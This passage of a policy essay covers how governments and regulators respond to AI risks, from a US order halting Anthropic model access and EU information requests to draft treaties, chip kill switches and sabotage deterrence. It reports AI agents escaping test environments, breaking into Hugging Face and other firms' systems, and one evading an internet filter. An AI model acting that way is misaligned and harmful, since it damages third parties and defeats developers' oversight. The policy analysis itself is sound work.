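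The department gave no written details of its concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping to find software flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow method, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix it. It obeyed the order, called it a misunderstanding, and argued that the same standard would halt almost all new releases in the industry.

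Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the controls. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed something, persuaded the officials or waited until they changed their minds. The purpose of the controls is also unclear, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk, and it had filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, accepted that the government needs a power to block dangerous models but objected that this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process.

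A binding instruction to a domestic firm can take a model out of use within hours if the firm runs the model on its own servers and only has to switch it off. The same kind of instruction would not have helped Clearview's European regulators reach their goal.

The shutdown caused problems abroad. The New Indian Express reported that European officials waited months to test Mythos because of the American controls, and that one official said it could happen again (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). White reported for the IAPP, a privacy association, that members of a European Parliament committee questioned Anthropic on 14 July about Washington's control over access to the company's models. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, describes the directive as a tactic that Washington tried and quickly reversed before going back to letting developers decide which customers were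 a security risk.

### When the developers' own agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. The models, running as agents that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems by using information it found online and guessing passwords (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

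None of these companies had put the escaped versions of their models on sale, so it is debatable whether these cases count as deployment. This section includes them because regulators treated them as possible breaches of the rules on how developers control their systems.

The companies restricted their own work before any authority told them to. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It later explained in *Path to Astra* that it had also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused most other work with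 its most capable models, and Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of its next model.

No regulator is known to have ordered a halt, so in practice these pauses took the place of enforcement. It is less clear whether the companies paused to forestall an order. Both briefed the European Commission before going public, days before its new powers began (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But they had other reasons to be careful. OpenAI faced a lawsuit over Hugging Face, both companies needed business customers to trust them, and an escaped agent can also damage its owner's systems.

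The weakness of a self-imposed pause is that the company decides how much to stop and when to restart. The September escape happened 23 days after OpenAI lifted the hold on its largest training run, so whatever it had fixed in August was not enough. Outsiders also learned of the pauses from the companies themselves. A regulator's order could have required an inspection and set a condition for restarting.

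American and Australian institutions were slower. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the intrusions cannot have prompted it. The agents had also reached Australian websites, and Australia's parliament held a hearing. A hearing puts executives' answers on record, but a committee cannot order a foreign developer to change how it tests models. Developers may face more such questions in Washington. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine several subjects, including developers' disclosure of safety incidents.

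### The EU's first information requests

For a year before its enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission's AI Office tried to persuade developers through what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but at least some must have been sent earlier, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

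The AI Office sent two sets of requests for information. One asked developers of advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models once customers are using them. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. These companies had not responded to a milder step, so the AI Office took a stronger one, much as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend. The security questions, however, also went to developers that had already volunteered documents. A developer that ignored a request could be fined, although the letters were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in Europe.

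The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. In October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' reporting, says the AI Office had judged the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about the intrusions, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices since, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the earlier requests and had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had still learned of some from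 the press. She suspected that the developers did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, even the threat of fines cannot ensure complete answers to information requests, because a company cannot report incidents it has not noticed.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say current rules do not apply to research and testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The Commission's reading is sensible as policy, since otherwise a developer could avoid the Act by keeping a model in testing indefinitely. No court has yet ruled on it.

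As of 24 November, the Commission was still gathering information (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which three civil-society groups and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups pressing for early enforcement, had said in July that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). But three months is a short time for a complicated inquiry, and the AI Office has only about 125 staff.

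The Commission also has to consider how the US government would respond. After the EU announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The Commission has strong leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic because they have European customers, but using it could start a dispute with the US government, which has already retaliated for the fine on X.

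### States that deploy AI unlawfully

No state appears to have faced an international response for breaking a rule made specifically for AI. Few such rules bind governments in the uses where a breach would matter most. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts military and national security systems. The nearest cases concern surveillance, and the responses relied on human rights law or export controls.

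In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police tracked him down, and he said they had used facial recognition. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression by using the technology against a peaceful demonstrator, and awarded him €9,800. But Russia had already left the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

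The United States went further with China. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Xinjiang's public security bureau and its local branches on the Entity List, together with eight technology companies, including the facial recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii. The department accused them of taking part in mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The listing was an intermediate response aimed partly at state bodies. However, it responded to a whole campaign of repression rather than to AI use alone, and it set no condition about AI that China could have met to get the police taken off the list. Beijing denied the abuses and demanded that Washington withdraw the listing.

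## Proposed international AI agreements and their escalation steps

No international body has yet caught a government breaking a treaty on AI, so nobody knows which responses would work. Researchers have drafted agreements and suggested responses to a breach, based on what they expect to work. Many clauses come from older treaties, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) caution in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will achieve its aim.

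### A draft treaty with few steps before sanctions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier research agenda left the escalation ladder as an open question. A later draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the institute would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A technical body would coordinate inspections.

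The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations need advance approval. Any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. This would be a deep treaty in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense, and its members would have much to gain by cheating.

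Under Article XI, any party may raise a concern about another party's compliance. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge receipt and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the council to help or to order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Companies and individuals cannot start this procedure, although the draft protects whistleblowers who report violations.

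If the council finds a violation, it can respond short of sanctions by requiring more monitoring, restricting the state's AI activities or making it give up AI hardware. It can also call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include the use of force, and it does not have to try the milder measures first.

Other articles allow the technical body to pause work. It can halt an approved training run that shows worrying capabilities, or require a facility to switch off its chips if monitoring cannot show that they are being used only for permitted work.

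The council's voting rule limits all of this, because every active decision needs consensus. While the United States and China are the council's only members, each can block a finding against itself or a friendly country. Even a challenge inspection in China would need China's vote. Scher and colleagues defend the rule as reflecting who holds power over AI, and they expect both countries to keep monitoring each other through their own intelligence services. But the formal procedure would constrain the agreement's smaller members far more than the two countries that matter most.

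### What one party may do alone

Article XII allows any party to take protective actions if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The target can be a party, a state outside the agreement or a private group. The permitted actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

The draft calls these actions a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions for stopping. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

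However, any party can bomb a data centre on its own judgement, without the council's permission, even though a single extra inspection requires the consent of both the United States and China. The council reviews the bombing afterwards, but the United States could block a finding that its own bombing was unjustified.

The draft's definitions also make protective actions easier to justify. If someone trains a model without approval and in breach of the limits, the parties must assume that the aim was superintelligence. This means they don't have to argue about intentions, but a company's failure to file a form could become grounds for a strike.

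The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack, and a state outside the treaty has not agreed to treat it as one.

### Steps for doubtful evidence

Article XI sets out measures for violations the council has confirmed. Inspectors will often have weaker evidence, such as a power reading that does not match the declared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the think tank RAND, suggests five increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings.

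The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. It could then focus its investigation on the suspicious company or building by interviewing more staff and checking a larger sample of chips. This takes time and money from the inspected side, which gives it a reason to keep careful records.

More intrusive checks come next. Routine tests would ideally reveal only whether a company had complied, so that inspectors could not steal its model. In a suspicious case, the tests could reveal more, and the company's own employees could examine its declarations by hand. As a last step, foreign inspectors could read the code.

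In extreme cases, the inspecting side could demand that the other side switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this could be very expensive. A shutdown would also prove only that the declared clusters were not breaking the rules, because a secret one could keep running.

The harshest response is a partial penalty, meant for a state that hides a large violation by splitting it into many small, doubtful ones. Suppose a state divides a forbidden project into five parts, and the evidence on each makes a violation 30% likely. If the other states act only when a violation is more likely than not, the state receives no penalty. If they impose 30% of the full penalty for each part, the total is one and a half times the full penalty. But an innocent state would also receive 30% of the penalty if the evidence once made a violation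 look 30% likely. International law would not excuse a countermeasure against that state, so a treaty would have to authorise such penalties explicitly.

This sequence could fill the gap in the draft treaty between a state's explanation and the council's finding. Most of its steps gather information, so acting on a mistaken suspicion would do limited damage. But Baker and colleagues do not specify who would decide to move from one step to the next, and the United States and China would be most likely to disagree about that decision.

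### Switching chips off automatically

Chips could carry out some of these steps without a vote. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor sealed in a tamper-resistant case with an AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. It could also enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above a certain size until the model had passed safety tests.

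The processor could also require a digitally signed operating licence to work. If each licence lasted 30 days and renewal depended on a successful inspection, a government that turned inspectors away would lose the use of its chips within a month, without anyone having to order a punishment. Once it let inspectors in and passed, a new signature would restore the chips undamaged. This would restrict access while giving the government a clear way to regain it, which most of the measures used so far against AI developers have not done.

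If a chip needs signatures from both the United States and China to keep running, either country can shut down the other's chips, perhaps during an unrelated dispute over tariffs. If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when both countries refuse to sign, so each can protect its own companies. To guard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature, but that rule would also protect a violator with a powerful ally. The draft treaty has the same problem, since the council would control its remote switch.

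Scher and colleagues also mention a "mutual killswitch" that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. That would be a poor intermediate step, because a country whose chips had been disabled could not get them back by complying.

The main objection is that states will not accept a remote switch controlled by a rival. China has already reacted to a suspected one. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. Beijing was objecting to a switch that only Americans would control, so the episode does not show that it would refuse a mutual one, but it suggests China would want to inspect every part of the design.

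Aarne and Petrie propose that the rival blocs design the processor together, or that each bloc supply its own processor and the chip work only when both agree. The design could also guarantee a minimum amount of computing. They concede that many important states might reject chips with binding rules. A state that secretly found a flaw could remove the limits on its own chips while its rivals' chips remained restricted.

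They therefore expect an agreement based on verification alone to be more stable. The chips would report violations but could not stop them, so if one side cheated, the other could resume its own programme at once, and the cheater would gain only a small lead.

In their simple model of this choice, even a modest risk of catastrophe could keep both sides in an agreement. Suppose a state values the present balance of power at 100, winning an AI race at 150 and losing at 0, and would have a 75% chance of winning if it cheated first. Cheating has an expected value of 112.5, so the state cheats. Now add a 10% chance that the race ends in a catastrophe, which the state values at minus 100. The expected value of cheating falls to about 91, and the state stays in the agreement. The result depends on how seriously leaders take the danger. If the state regards a catastrophe as no worse than losing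 the race, the expected value of cheating is just over 101, and it still cheats.

Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a capable government. Until then, their draft agreement relies on inspectors at the data centres.

### When a violation needs fewer chips

Every step described so far, except an expiring licence, requires someone to find the violation. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a data centre must be before inspectors can no longer find it. They call the point at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point".

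| Size in H100 chips | Approximate power use | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling towers, unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment |

Satellites can find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. Detection is much less reliable for smaller sites. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a government is actively concealing it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

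A forbidden training run can already fit into a site well below that size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach their proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would take about 12 days, and the hundred in the container about four months. Inspectors could not search every possible site. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 100 kilowatts worldwide.

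The problem grows as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and just over 120 in four. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, a rule that would be even harder to police than the ban on large runs.

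Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already know about, because inspectors can watch each of them however low the limit is. New chips are also fairly easy to track, since very few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million of them and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

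Expiring licences would help here, because a hidden chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Aarne and Petrie suggest using them when a government claims to have lost some chips. But this works only for chips made or refitted with the mechanism, and a government planning to cheat would hide older chips without it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears the project would give the rival lasting dominance. If every major power expects this, none has reason to seek such dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists without any treaty.

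The possible attacks range from covert hacking that spoils a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain this escalation ladder to one another in advance and to build data centres far from cities. Inspections could then reassure rivals that they did not need to sabotage a project.

Critics doubt that a state could recognize a dangerous AI project in time to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in 2025 that governments have limited insight into rival projects and no clear threshold for acting, and that sabotage might delay a project only briefly. A dangerous advance in AI may look like ordinary research, which would make it harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. RAND analysts warned that a preventive attack could also start the war that the threat of attack was meant to avoid.

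Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that AI companies keep secrets poorly, so spies could learn a great deal about their progress. They also argued that a state could use hacking long before it considered missiles, and that deterrence could survive some uncertainty about the line. The reply about spies is persuasive for a large company with thousands of employees but weaker for a small state project, particularly if Koopmanschap and Barten are right about how well a government can hide one.

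A hacking attack is less likely to lead to war if the attacker can deny it, but then the victim may blame the failed training run on a software fault. The victim receives no demand and doesn't learn what it could do to make the attacks stop.

Sabotage resembles an intermediate response in that it aims to stop a project rather than punish anyone. But the damage is often permanent, and a covert attacker doesn't state what the target could do to make the attacks stop. The draft treaty places sabotage after sanctions, and the law on countermeasures forbids the use of force. A strike can also end the supervision that milder measures depend on, as happened in Iran in 2025.

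The intermediate response closest to sabotage would be to disable a state's chips with a switch that the state had accepted in advance. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual power to disable chips as a less explosive version of deterrence by sabotage. The threat would give a weaker state bargaining power, and if that state used the switch, the other side could recover by negotiating.

### An undeclared training run

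Suppose both drafts are in force and a company runs a private data centre with 1,000 H100s in a small country. The company has declared the centre for running existing models. On a routine visit, inspectors find that it has been training a new model there for three and a half days. The run has used 3 × 10²³ operations, enough to require approval, but the company did not ask for it. In another eight days the run will pass the absolute limit. The government denies knowing about the training.

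| Stage | Draft treaty | Sequence of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The technical body gives the inspectors' findings to the United States and China | The inspecting side asks for clarification |
| Halt | The host government must stop the run; the technical body can also require the chips to be off, unless Washington or Beijing vetoes this | The inspecting side can demand a pause as an emergency measure |
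| Explanation | Any party can demand one within five days | Part of the clarification |
| Wider search | The council can order inspections of other sites by consensus | Closer checks on the company, then access to its code |
| Consequences | The council can require monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions | A partial penalty if the evidence remains doubtful |
| Action by one state | Any party with credible evidence can take protective action | Not covered |

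The host government has to halt the run before replying or admitting inspectors. If it took its full five days to reply and another day to admit inspectors to a second site, only two days would remain before the run passed the limit. The draft treaty requires the host to stop an illegal run as soon as it learns of one, from any source. But the treaty does not authorise the inspectors to cut the power themselves if the host does nothing.

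The government's denial matters less than it would under general international law. The government promised to prevent such runs within its borders and failed, so nobody has to prove that it directed the company. What it knew should still influence the response, but the draft treaty does not distinguish a government that lacked trained inspectors from one that secretly approved the run. The closer checks that Baker and colleagues propose could help, since employees might reveal whether any official knew. Baker and colleagues also suggest that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

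Neither draft includes a measure against the company alone. The host country would have to punish it under national law, and might be reluctant to do so if the company was a large employer. The treaty's list of remedies covers hardware but does not mention the half-trained model, which the company may already have copied elsewhere. Article XI also sets no conditions for lifting extra monitoring or returning hardware. Only protective actions, the harshest measures in the treaty, have rules on when they must end.

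The most dangerous gap in the draft is that it does not define an emergency. Another party could argue on the first day that the unauthorised run was presumably aimed at superintelligence and that eight days was too little time for sanctions. It could then attack the data centre while the government was still preparing its reply.

If the data centre were in China, the Chinese government could block both the finding and any penalty. The United States would then have only the measures it could take alone, from ending cooperation to a military strike. China would have promised not to retaliate against a justified protective action, but it would decide for itself whether the action was justified.
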